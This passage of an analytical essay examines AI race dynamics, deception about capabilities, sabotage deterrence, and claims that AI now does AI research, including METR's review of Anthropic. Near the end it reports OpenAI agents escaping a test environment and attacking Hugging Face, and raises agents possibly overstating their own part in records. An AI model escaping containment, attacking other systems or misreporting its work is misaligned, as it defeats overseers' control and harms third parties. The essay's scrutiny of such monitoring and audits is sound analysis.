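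As in the 1980s, the display had to impress recruits and funders as well as the rival, in this case Beijing. Hegseth wrote that the best American talent would notice the department's "accelerated posture", and he ordered special pay to attract it. He also planned to draw on private investment and money from Congress.

A rival should treat the strategy as better evidence of intent than of a lead. Hegseth accepted in writing that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (AI systems not reliably doing what people want). This is a believable sign that the department will tolerate more accidents, because he will have to answer for that sentence if something goes wrong. But a country that feared it was behind could have issued the same orders for the same reasons, so they are weak evidence of who is ahead.

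The strategy also gives the department's managers reasons to exaggerate. Officials will rank projects by speed and impact every month, and future funding will depend mainly on each system's measured use and contribution. The department will review the budgets of exercises that do not make meaningful use of AI. A commander can satisfy this rule by adding an AI tool to an exercise that does not need one. Usage is easy to count, but it shows only that people opened the tool. Similarly, the rating of the Brilliant Pebbles flight as "90 percent successful" depended on which objectives the managers counted.

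Hegseth's plans for testing are less clear. He orders officials to "eliminate blockers" to data sharing, security approvals, and "test and evaluation and certification", along with other policies that slow down new systems. This could mean removing whatever delays tests, or cutting tests because they cause delay. A new board may waive any requirement not set by law, which would let the department adopt the second meaning. Hegseth also orders continuous field trials, with feedback in days. That is a reasonable way to learn how soldiers use a planning tool, but a poor way to find a rare fault that matters only in combat.

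The Nation, a left-leaning American magazine, predicted that this haste would "almost certainly" produce flawed weapons, high prices and a faster arms race. Hegseth's supporters can reply that military procurement was dangerously slow, and that a safe system delivered five years late is of little use. Neither side has published failure rates for systems the department approved under the new rules.

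Companies that sell AI to the military also overstate what it can do. In *DoD's AI Balancing Act*, Panter describes firms that marketed language models as able to replace intelligence analysts immediately, with better accuracy and speed. The firms often ignored the models' tendency to invent facts and their need for large, clean datasets, which the military often lacks. The article also cites research on proposed air-defence networks larger than Israel's Iron Dome. There are probably not enough data yet to build one that could safely fire on its own. SDI had a similar problem, because nobody could test the whole defence against the attack it was meant to stop.

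The article also criticises alarmists. Some studies had reported that language models tended to escalate simulated crises, often to nuclear war. In a counter-study, telling the model to "be cautious" or to consider de-escalation significantly reduced this. The result shows that the original findings were sensitive to the instructions given to the models, though removing a cautionary instruction might also make a system more dangerous. Panter mainly recommends that the department have its own technical staff test what companies sell. That would take time, which the January strategy treats as the scarcest resource.

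Declaring that AI is a race can also help to create one. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, set out the usual case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each state does better by racing whatever the other does. They reject it, partly because they think one state's racing makes its opponents more likely to race. If they are right, a state that exaggerates both its lead and how hard it is racing risks making its opponents speed up.

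### How a lead affects safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a simple model to calculate how a lead affects safety. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a fixed level of capability and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The probability that the winner's AI works equals the winner's safety level. If it doesn't work, it causes a disaster that affects everyone.

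A team's payoff is 1 if it wins and its AI works, 1 − e if a rival wins and the rival's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster. The variable e stands for enmity. If e = 0, the team does not mind who wins, and if e = 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams both know their capabilities, and the leader is ahead by D. If the leader chooses safety level s, the laggard can win only by choosing a level below s − D, which gives it a payoff of nearly s − D. If it lets the leader win, it gets s × (1 − e). Overtaking is not worthwhile if s − D is at most s × (1 − e), which is true when s is at most D/e. The leader therefore chooses a safety level of D/e, or 1 if D/e is more than 1.

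With a lead of 0.4 and enmity of 0.8, the leader's safety level is 0.5, so the race ends in disaster half the time. The laggard could overtake by cutting its own safety level to just under 0.1, but its expected payoff would then be slightly below the 0.1 it already expects if the leader wins. With a lead of 0.8 or more, the leader could choose complete safety and still win. A larger lead makes the race safer because the laggard would have to take too great a risk to catch up.

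### What false claims do in the model

Armstrong and colleagues assume that teams either know a capability or do not, so no team in their model can lie about one. The cases in the table are not from their paper; they extend the model to include false claims. The true lead is 0.4 and enmity is 0.8 in every row.

| Situation | Lead that the deceived team believes in | Leader's safety level | Winner | Chance of disaster | Leader's payoff | Laggard's payoff |
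|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both know the truth | none deceived | 0.5 | Leader | 50% | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Laggard overstates its capability and the leader believes it | 0.2 | 0.25 | Leader | 75% | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Leader overstates its capability and the laggard gives up | 0.8 | 1 | Leader | 0% | 1 | 0.2 |
| Leader overstates its capability and relaxes, but the laggard knows the truth | none deceived | 1 | Laggard | 40% | 0.12 | 0.6 |
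| Laggard understates its capability and the leader believes it | 0.8 | 1 | Laggard | 40% | 0.12 | 0.6 |

In this model, a laggard never gains by looking stronger than it is. If a boast convinces the leader that its lead has halved, the leader cuts its safety level from 0.5 to 0.25. The leader still wins, since its real lead has not changed, but its AI is now more likely to cause a disaster, and the laggard's payoff falls by half. Real laggards boast anyway because they want things the model leaves out, such as investors, recruits or a better bargaining position.

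A leader's boast can make everyone safer, but how much safer depends on whether the laggard gives up. If the laggard believes that the lead is 0.8 and gives up, the leader can take every precaution, and both sides end up better off. But the laggard has little reason to give up completely, because it expects a payoff of about 0.2 whether it stays out or makes a last attempt with a safety level just under 0.2. A leader that expects such an attempt must keep its own safety level just under 0.6 to be sure of winning. In that case, the boast would have raised safety by only about 0.1.

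If the laggard sees through the boast while the leader relaxes, the laggard can win with a safety level just under 0.6, and the leader's payoff falls from 0.5 to 0.12. On these figures, relaxing after a boast is worthwhile only if the chance that the laggard gives up is more than about 43 percent. A leader that discovers in time that nobody believed it can restore its payoff to 0.5. The danger is greatest for leaders who believe their own exaggerations, as Reagan seems to have done with SDI.

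The last lie in the table raises the liar's payoff the most. A laggard that convinces the leader it is far behind can overtake a careless leader and raise its own payoff from 0.1 to nearly 0.6. This agrees with Slantchev's argument that hiding strength can be worth more than displaying it. A leader should therefore be wary of reassuring news about its rival, particularly when the news comes from the rival.

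The exact numbers should not be taken as predictions. Armstrong and colleagues say they left out several things, including vague information about capabilities, different degrees of enmity between teams, and a race that develops gradually. In their model there is also only one prize, only the winner can cause a disaster, and nobody can inspect, bargain with or attack anyone else. A 50 percent chance of catastrophe is far above what officials have knowingly accepted. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable risk of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million.

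### How people behave when they are behind

The model assumes that a team far behind will calculate that catching up is not worth the risk, but people may not behave that way. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of volunteers compete in a simple race. In each round, a player chose Safe development, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. Unsafe choices also raised the chance that a player who won or tied would suffer a setback. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last.

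Players who were behind chose Unsafe more often than players who were ahead. Players were also more likely to choose Unsafe if their opponent had just done so, with odds almost twice as high in the fullest analyses. The researchers capped the risk of a setback at 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group, and expected a higher cap to make players more careful. But they found no significant difference in Unsafe choices between the 60 and 90 percent groups.

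This is a reason to doubt that a laggard will quietly give up when it hears a leader's boast. But the evidence is modest. The researchers ran these unplanned analyses after their original predictions failed. Being ahead affected choices mainly when both players had just chosen Safe, and the effect was statistically significant in only one of the two main versions of the analysis. The estimates suggest that being ahead no longer encouraged caution after a player's own Unsafe choice. The setback also harmed only the player who took the risk, whereas an AI disaster could harm both sides.

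### Whether it is safer to know a rival's strength

Rivals could not make false claims if they could see each other's capabilities, but Armstrong and colleagues found that such openness could make a race more dangerous. The table applies their formulas to two teams in two situations. The teams' capabilities vary at random, and a narrow range means that taking precautions sets a team back a lot compared with the differences in capability.

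| Chance of disaster | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Both capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enmity 1, capabilities between 0 and 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Enmity 0.5, capabilities between 0 and 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

When teams know each other's capabilities, two bitter rivals that are nearly level will each cut precautions to get past the other. If each team knows only its own capability, a weak team takes risks to make up for its weakness, which is dangerous when both teams are weak. Which situation is more dangerous depends on how hostile the teams are to each other and on how much skill matters.

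*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to the model, so the better performer does not always win. A parameter called decisiveness sets how much a small lead helps. If one state's performance is 0.1 ahead, its chance of winning is 52 percent when decisiveness is 1, 65 percent when it is 6, and 99 percent when it is 50. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because cutting corners is more likely to change who wins.

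In one model of AI races, public information about capabilities is usually safer than private information, except when the race is very decisive. In a plotted example with an enmity of 0.9, private information becomes safer above a decisiveness of 6. Below that level, states that learn they are far apart compete less hard, and this reduces the danger more than learning they are close increases it. If exaggerated claims make public information unreliable, they push a race towards the private case, and so make most races more dangerous. The comparison is imperfect, because a state that believes a false claim is misinformed, which could be worse than being ignorant.

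People disagree about whether AI is a decisive race. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that decisiveness is high when a technology predictably improves on an existing one, and low when nobody knows which approach will work. On this view, if more chips reliably produce better models, the race is decisive and there is less reason to expect openness to make it safer. The case for openness is stronger if the important advances will come from unpredictable discoveries.

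Risk also rises if the loser can cause a disaster too. In the simplest version of the model, no state knows its own capability or anyone else's. If enmity is 0.8 and the danger is split equally between the two sides, safety falls to 60 percent of its previous level, unless it was already at its maximum. This happens because each side bears the full disadvantage of its own caution, while its rival gets part of the benefit.

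### Khrushchev's missiles

Emery-Xu and colleagues also test their reasoning on history. In October 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". He hoped the Americans would decide they were too far behind to compete and accept Soviet demands. The US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead and privately expected it to have hundreds of missiles as early as 1959. But the United States built missiles faster. By 1961, when it discovered its mistake, the United States had 40 long-range missiles and the Soviet Union had four. By 1965 the United States had more than 1,000.

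Americans believed Khrushchev's boast, but they responded by working harder to catch up, not by giving up as he had wanted (the third row of the table of false claims). The researchers argue that he might have succeeded if he had proved his claims, because the United States would then have known that it could not catch up. This is doubtful. Giving up makes sense only when coming second is worth almost nothing, and a missile force is useful even to the side that gets it second, so a country as wealthy as the United States might have built the missiles anyway.

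The researchers treat the launch of Sputnik, the first satellite, as the opposite case. It publicly demonstrated a real capability, showed that the two sides were close, and started a space race. But the rocket that launched Sputnik was a version of the Soviet long-range missile, and the launch came in the same month as Khrushchev's boast. The Americans were responding to a real rocket and an imaginary stockpile at the same time, so it is hard to say which drove the build-up.

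The third case is South Africa, which secretly assembled its first nuclear weapon in 1979 and had six by 1990. No rival raced to match it, and other countries responded only moderately. Secrecy may have helped prevent a race, though few of South Africa's neighbours could have built such weapons even if they had known. A race may also start without a boast. During the Second World War, American officials overestimated Germany's progress towards an atomic bomb, and Albert Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the American bomb if he had known that Germany would fail.

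Which of these patterns AI follows may depend on how hostile the rivals are. According to *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a laggard that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, does not use a risky technology until it has caught up with the leader. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite another model in which a large gap lowers risk between mild rivals and raises it between bitter ones. A leader's boast might therefore calm a rival that mostly wants to trade and alarm one that fears for its survival.

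### When a boast invites sabotage

A rival that fears for its survival may attack the leader's laboratories instead of trying to catch up. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that the great powers are already close to the point where this could happen. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran Scale AI, which sells AI services to the American military. They define superintelligence as AI that is vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. A state that built it and kept control could dominate all the others, while losing control would endanger everyone, so other states would have reason to stop the project either way.

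*Superintelligence Strategy* describes a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state could secretly corrupt a rival's training run, hack its data centres or, at the extreme, bomb them. Each state would expect such an attack if it made a bid for dominance, so none would try. States have considered similar attacks before. In the early 1960s, the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme.

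A state that exaggerates its nuclear arsenal may be safer for it, because an enemy that fears retaliation is less likely to strike. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), however, a state that exaggerates its progress towards superintelligence gives its enemy a reason to strike now. It could be attacked for a capability it does not have, and would have nothing extra to defend itself with. Exaggerating its ability to spy on and sabotage others would be more useful, since that ability is what is supposed to deter them.

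A boast can be dangerous even if the rival mostly disbelieves it. Suppose that sabotage always works, and that the rival would lose 10 units by attacking, including from the likely retaliation, and 40 by failing to stop a real superintelligence. The rival should attack if it thinks the chance that the project is real is more than 25 percent. In the earlier example of an AI developer's announcement, a bare claim of success raised an outsider's belief from 20 to 27 percent, which would be enough to cross that threshold. All these numbers are invented, but in general, weak evidence can change the decision when the feared loss is large.

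A state that says it will have superintelligence within a year tells rivals how long they have to act. Claiming to have it already might deter an attack, if anyone believes the claim, because sabotage would come too late. The most dangerous claim is therefore the moderate one that superintelligence is near. Companies make the same kind of claim to investors, and a foreign intelligence service may not discount an American company's forecast as sales talk, particularly if the government is repeating it.

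### Whether a state could tell how close its rival is

MAIM works only if states can recognise a dangerous project in time. Arnold, in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), doubts that they can. Chips, computing power and data centres are the easiest things to watch, but progress may depend as much on new algorithms, model designs and more efficient use of data. A breakthrough might happen faster than spies could report it. At least a dozen American laboratories, some with many sites, are developing advanced models, as are others in allied countries. Spying could also look like an attempt to steal the technology, which would raise tensions.

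Overestimating or underestimating a rival's progress in AI could be disastrous. The United States might see China stockpiling advanced chips for a national cloud service, wrongly conclude that China was racing for superintelligence, and attack. Or it might miss a new model design and lose its chance to respond. Each state would also know that the other might strike first, which would give both a reason to strike before they were sure.

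Arnold also expects states to deceive each other, mostly by understating their progress. A state that fears sabotage wants to appear harmless, and advanced AI could help it produce convincing false evidence. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that racing itself is likely to make states more secretive. A state that had learned to expect exaggeration, and so discounted every claim of strength, would then underestimate rivals that were concealing their progress.

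As partial answers, Hendrycks and colleagues propose that states give each other some view into their data centres, agree in advance which actions would trigger which responses, and build data centres away from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people. They also argue that a single national project large enough to seek dominance would be visible from satellites. This is plausible for a huge new complex in a desert but less convincing for work spread across existing commercial data centres, where the same chips can be used to train a dangerous model one month and answer customers' questions the next.

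Arnold's best-known example of outsiders missing a breakthrough, the surprise over DeepSeek's R1 model in January 2025, is weaker than it looks. DeepSeek had published a technical report on the underlying model a month earlier, and many people had not paid attention. Overlooking public information is a different problem from secrecy, and much easier to fix. Many leading Chinese models are also free to download, which Arnold accepts makes them easier to observe, although downloading them does not reveal what a laboratory is holding back.

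Deterrence can also work when detection is uncertain, since a state might hold back if it thought there was a one-in-three chance of losing its data centres. A false alarm does less damage if it leads to small, reversible sabotage rather than bombing, since a corrupted training run can be restarted. But the same uncertainty means a state could be attacked for a project it was not pursuing, and it would then have gained nothing by its restraint.

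A state wrongly suspected of being close to superintelligence would want to prove that it was not, which is harder than proving that it was. A strong state can easily imitate a weak one by keeping its best model private and publishing an older one, so a declaration of weakness is as easy to fake as a boast. Inspecting data centres would give better evidence, provided that the inspectors can find all of them and tell what the chips are doing.

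## Claims that AI now does AI research, and the demand for outside checks

A rival that inspected data centres could learn how much computing power a laboratory has, but not how quickly the laboratory is improving its models. In September 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both published figures on their rate of improvement, and both said that AI now does a large part of the work of building the next AI. Researchers use the term recursive self-improvement for AI building its own successor without people. This might make progress much faster, so the companies' claims matter more to rivals and legislators than a leaderboard score. The claims are also harder to check, because most of the evidence is in the companies' private work records.

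### OpenAI's "research intern"

In October 2025 Sam Altman predicted that by September 2026 OpenAI would have an AI assistant that could do the research work of an intern, with a more advanced system to follow by March 2028, as eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* recounts. On 6 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had met the first deadline "according to our measurements". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines a research intern as a system that does clearly specified research work under human direction and can handle some tasks that would take a skilled researcher several days.

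Many of the measurements concern how much OpenAI's researchers use agents, AI programs that work through a task in many steps. By mid-August the median researcher used more than $600 of computing a day, at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and one in ten used more than $7,000. The agents together ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day a person worked. Before June they ran for fewer hours than the staff worked.

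An agent that ran all night and produced nothing useful would still add to the 3.1. eWeek pointed out that the number measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace. Heavy use is some evidence that the agents help, since busy people tend to drop tools that waste their time. But researchers who don't pay for the computing have little reason to use it sparingly.

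OpenAI also tried to measure success by having an AI system review agent sessions from January to July. The system judged whether the agent had done what the researcher asked and estimated how long a person would have needed. Success rates generally rose, but in more than half of the successful tasks estimated to take a person four to eight hours, a researcher had stepped in at least once.

OpenAI left out sessions whose outcome was uncertain, which could make the success rates look better than they were. For example, if 60 of 100 sessions succeed, 20 fail and 20 are unclear, leaving out the unclear ones gives a success rate of 75 percent. If the unclear sessions all failed, the true rate would be 60 percent.

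None of this contradicts the announcement, because the definition allows for human direction and OpenAI named no required success rate. A system that finished one three-day task in five, with a researcher correcting it every hour, might qualify. OpenAI also acknowledged that overall progress would probably not keep pace with its usage figures, that its supply of computing had grown too, and that people still decide what to research. Someone who heard only that OpenAI had built a research intern would probably imagine something more independent.

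In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the futurist Ramez Naam used OpenAI's own charts to argue that its agents are much less independent than benchmarks suggest. He reported that the agents succeeded without help 86 percent of the time on tasks a person could do in under 15 minutes. The longest tasks they could do unaided 80 percent of the time were those that take a person about 15 minutes. By contrast, METR had estimated that Claude Mythos could complete 80 percent of software tasks that take people three hours.

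Small failure rates add up over a long project. If an agent has an 86 percent chance of completing each step of a 20-step project unaided, it will complete all 20 unaided only about 5 percent of the time. An agent that notices its mistakes and tries again would do better, and recovering from mistakes is a large part of research.

Naam's reading probably understates what the agents can do. A researcher may interrupt an agent that would have succeeded, either because they changed their mind or to save a few minutes. Naam also acknowledged that OpenAI's tasks differ from METR's. In November, his *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* added newer data from OpenAI and Google. He found that OpenAI's 80 percent task length had grown much more slowly between June and October than well-known forecasts implied. He wrote that he used little data from Anthropic because the company had not released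 anything as detailed.

### How Anthropic arrived at 26 percent

On 17 September Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes how the company got this number. Anthropic used Slack messages and other internal records to rate the work on a scale developed by Epoch AI, which runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works with no person involved. At AL3, AI does large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4, the "leads" level, it does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic noted that its own models made the ratings.

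The share of work at AL4 rose from under 1 percent in February to 26 percent in August. More than 90 percent of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. Ghaffary made the result sound slightly stronger in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, describing more than a quarter of the work as "driven by" Claude, a phrase that leaves out the human supervisor.

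Having Claude rate Claude's work is an obvious weakness. Suppose the true share at AL4 was 13 percent, and Claude rated all of that work correctly but also wrongly put 15 percent of the other work at AL4. It would then report 26 percent. But Claude put less than 1 percent of February's work at AL4, so if the same model rated both months in the same way, it can't have been wrongly raising 15 percent of other work to that level. Most of the increase is therefore likely to be real.

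The increase could still be misleading if the records changed. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time in August. If agents wrote more of the messages and summaries used by the rating model, and overstated their own part, the share would rise for that reason alone. There is no public evidence that this happened, but an auditor could easily check by comparing a few summaries with what people remember doing.

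A percentage of "work" also depends on the unit, such as tasks or hours. If Claude leads 26 of 100 tasks, and each of those would take a person one hour while each of the others would take five, its 26 percent of the tasks makes up less than 7 percent of the hours.

Anthropic published figures on its oversight of the agents at the same time. An automatic monitor checks every action before an agent takes it, and in August it blocked about one decision in 47,000, or roughly 21,000 out of a billion. This low rate could mean that the agents behave well or that the monitor misses a lot. To tell the difference, somebody has to deliberately attempt forbidden actions and count how many get through. METR has done some work of this kind for Anthropic, and its *Featured Research* lists a March 2026 exercise in attacking Anthropic's monitoring systems.

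### Whether more automation means faster progress

People often took the 26 percent figure as a measure of speed. In the same month, Anthropic reported that it had not seen a sustained doubling in the pace of its progress. The figure and the report can both be true, because a process can only go as fast as its slowest parts allow. Anthropic had already run into this limit by June. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reported that once Claude was writing most of the code, human review had become the constraint.

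The figure of more than 90 percent got less attention than the 26 percent but could matter more. If all research consists of tasks done one after another, and Claude does its 26 percent instantly, research goes only 1.35 times as fast, because the other 74 percent takes as long as before. If Claude instead makes its 26 percent five times faster, doubles the speed of the 64 percent where it collaborates, and leaves the last 10 percent alone, the total time falls to about 47 percent of the original and research goes slightly more than twice as fast. These speeds are invented, and the calculation ignores the time researchers spend waiting for computers to finish experiments.

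Outside evidence suggests that judgement is the hardest part of AI research to automate. In July 2026 Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two papers is a small sample, since agents with an even chance of producing an acceptable paper would still fail twice in a row a quarter of the time. The original authors may also have been strict judges of rival answers to their own questions, though they knew those questions better than anyone. The result fits OpenAI's finding that high-level planning makes up very little of what its agents write.

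### What METR found inside Anthropic

METR, an outside body, has since examined the question from inside Anthropic. It worked there from 12 August to 29 October and saw test scores for unreleased models, data on computing and staffing, and internal surveys, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). It also interviewed about 15 employees. METR published its conclusions on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

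METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main evidence was an index of benchmark scores, which had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the earlier period, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not explain the acceleration. It guessed that the use of AI accounted for about 80 percent of it. On the simplest reading, about 0.7 of the extra 0.9 in the pace came from AI and 0.2 from everything else.

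*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the 1.9 figure varies from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. The index is Anthropic's own version of a public one run by Epoch AI. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd found that Anthropic's version showed Mythos making six months of progress in two, while outsiders' estimates on the public version put it on the existing trend. He guessed that Anthropic's version contains more coding tasks, which would make it a better guide to research speed but also favour a company that specialises in coding. METR also warned that the index measures tasks that are easy to verify, and that growth before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster by comparison.

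In informal Slack polls in October, employees using the best internal model estimated on average that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, twice what they had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR called these polls, which produced the most impressive numbers, very weak evidence because people answered with little effort and an individual's productivity gain isn't the same as the company's. The polls can be consistent with the index, since if half of the company's research went 12 times as fast and the other half didn't change, the whole would go about 1.8 times as fast. In May, METR had already criticised Anthropic for relying on a staff survey in its February risk report, partly because the sample was small and people find such questions hard to answer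 accurately.

The November estimate differs from Anthropic's September finding of no sustained doubling mostly because of timing. The blogger thezvi traces the estimates in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Anthropic put the speed-up at 1.5 or more in the document it published with Claude Opus 5.5 in September, and at about 1.7 in the one for Haiku 5.5. METR got 1.9 by adding models that Anthropic had not yet released. The early estimates may have been honest but out of date within weeks.

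METR also thought Anthropic had been too reassuring about a threshold in its own safety policy. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. A company has reason to tell investors that AI is transforming its research, but it also has reason to tell regulators that it hasn't reached the point where it must do more about safety, so an auditor who looks only for exaggeration will miss cases where the company understates its progress.

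### How much the METR check should count

METR is close to being an independent evaluator, but not fully. It takes no payment for this work, but companies including Anthropic give it free access to their models, and it needs their goodwill to continue. METR designed the analysis, but Anthropic supplied the data. Anthropic could also redact anything non-public from the report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR kept the right to disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* concluded that deciding how much of the report to believe takes a lot of guesswork.

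METR also has mixed interests. Its work matters more if AI is dangerous, so a finding of rapid acceleration helps it. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors might welcome the same finding. However, thezvi noted that METR's team had not expected to find substantial acceleration, which makes it less likely that they invented the result.

After the report came out, several well-known forecasters predicted that very powerful AI would arrive sooner than they had expected. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, an exasperated thezvi asked whether people had really needed "three people from METR" to believe much the same thing Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying for months. It was reasonable that many did, because a company that wants to look fast might announce acceleration whether or not it had any, while an outside team that saw the data and found none would probably have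 reported that. METR's figure of 1.9 was also not much higher than the 1.7 Anthropic had published, so people probably changed their minds because of who was reporting it.

### The checks that companies and governments promised

In June, Anthropic said that Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the company's code and called for a verifiable way for laboratories in several countries to slow or pause development together. In a statement titled "Pacing the frontier", more than 1,350 employees of leading AI companies called for an international effort to build the technical and governance tools needed to manage the speed of AI development.

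On 12 September Dario Amodei published an essay calling for government regulation and a broader slowdown. Anthropic committed to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, with access to systems and data comparable to its employees', and Altman pledged that OpenAI would match this. OpenAI also wrote that the law should require companies to publicly track their progress towards recursive self-improvement. Mark Zuckerberg supported independent evaluators too. Altman and Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, argued that companies could pace themselves safely. President Trump called the fears "a hoax", according to Ghaffary, and rejected new rules. But on 29 September he signed a voluntary accord at the White House with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI.

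| Check | What it provides | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Outsiders inside the company with access like an employee's | The company that made the promise |
| White House accord | Internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee | Nobody, since it is voluntary |
| Illinois law | Audits from 2028 | The state |
| US-China dialogue | Talks and a channel for reporting AI incidents | Nobody, and it includes no inspections |

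Only the Illinois law is binding, and its first audits aren't due until the year OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher. If Anthropic keeps improving its models at the pace METR measured, its models in early 2028 will be ahead of today's by more than two years of progress at its earlier pace.

### Did the claims or the security breaches produce these demands?

Telling the Future's *Is This the Singularity?* describes how, in July, hundreds of OpenAI's agents escaped a supposedly isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Other incidents followed or came to light. The demand for outside checks seems to have come from boasts about automated research as well as from these breaches.

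The order of events supports this for some of the demands. OpenAI paused part of its training after the attack, and in September it promised regular reports on unauthorised behaviour by its models, according to Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. The Indian Express presented Amodei's call for a slowdown as a response to the hacking incidents. The internal controls, auditor and board committee in the White House accord also fit, because a company might be expected to adopt them after losing control of its own systems, and none of them measures how fast its research is going.

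Other demands came before the attack. *When AI Builds AI*, a report by CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes a July 2025 workshop that called automated AI research a possible source of major strategic surprise and recommended preparing at once. Anthropic asked for a verifiable pause a month before the attack. In *When AI builds itself*, the company explained that public benchmarks cannot show how much AI speeds up AI development and that measuring this requires direct evidence from inside companies. METR's review of Anthropic's staff survey came out in May. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company had started the process leading to the November assessment earlier in the year because it expected progress to accelerate, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

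The breaches probably explain why presidents and chief executives were discussing AI controls in September. But some of the proposed checks measure the speed of research, which a company worried only about break-ins would not need to know. Those checks came from the claims that AI now does AI research, and from the people making those claims. The two causes are hard to separate completely, because an agent good enough to speed up research is also better at breaking into other companies, and Amodei's essay discussed both self-improvement and safety.

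Employees also had influence. Ghaffary credits the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives", with increasing public anxiety in the week before the essay. Coxon and the signers of the statement could see unpublished results at work, so they didn't need company announcements to know how fast AI was advancing.

The companies' calls for checks deserve some suspicion. Warning that your product is becoming dangerously powerful also advertises it, and a slowdown would benefit whichever company is ahead. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reported that OpenAI's chief scientist published his call for a slowdown and mandatory safety rules at the same time as the company's account of its accelerating research. But Anthropic invited an outsider, METR, to look at its data and then let it publish a review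 that disagreed with the company, which an advertiser would not normally do.

### Six questions for a legislator

A legislator who hears that AI does a quarter of a company's research can check the claim by asking six specific questions, since asking only whether it is true won't settle the matter. The questions serve the same purpose as GAO's comparison of plans, results and claims for the SDI tests, and each would have exposed a misleading claim described earlier.

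| Question | Earlier case it would have caught | Answer for Anthropic's 26 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Did someone write the goal down beforehand? | The claim that an interceptor had told a target from decoys | Partly: Epoch AI wrote the scale, but Anthropic set no target in advance |
| Did anyone reduce the objectives? | The Brilliant Pebbles flight that was "90 percent successful" | Cannot be judged from a first release |
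| What help did the system get? | The enhanced target of 1984 and Google's Gemini video | A person supervised all of it; how often people stepped in is unpublished |
| How many attempts were there? | Meta's 27 private models on LMArena | Unpublished |
| Who scored the result? | Companies that report their own benchmark scores | Anthropic's own models |
| Can an outsider repeat the test? | The Llama 4 model that differed from the one people could download | No, because the records are private |

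The 26 percent figure does poorly on this list, though it would do much worse if Anthropic had invented the scale or claimed full autonomy. The figure is good evidence that Claude's share of the work grew very quickly in six months, but much weaker evidence that the share is 26 percent rather than, say, 15.

The scoring problem is easy to fix. An auditor could draw 400 pieces of work at random from the August records and have people who don't work for Anthropic place each one on Epoch AI's scale. That sample would give the share to within about four percentage points. At ten minutes each, the job would take one person less than two weeks. If the human raters got 24 percent, there would be little cause for concern about Claude rating itself, but if they got 12 percent, the published figure would need correcting.

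The answer to the question about help should include a number as well as a label. OpenAI has published how often people intervened in its agents' successful tasks, and a legislator could ask Anthropic for the same figure. The question about attempts should cover how many agent runs people threw away, since abandoned work may leave few records and so be missing from the total. It should also cover how many versions of the index the company tried before choosing this one. A company that tests several definitions and publishes the most striking result has the same advantage as one that enters 27 models on a leaderboard.

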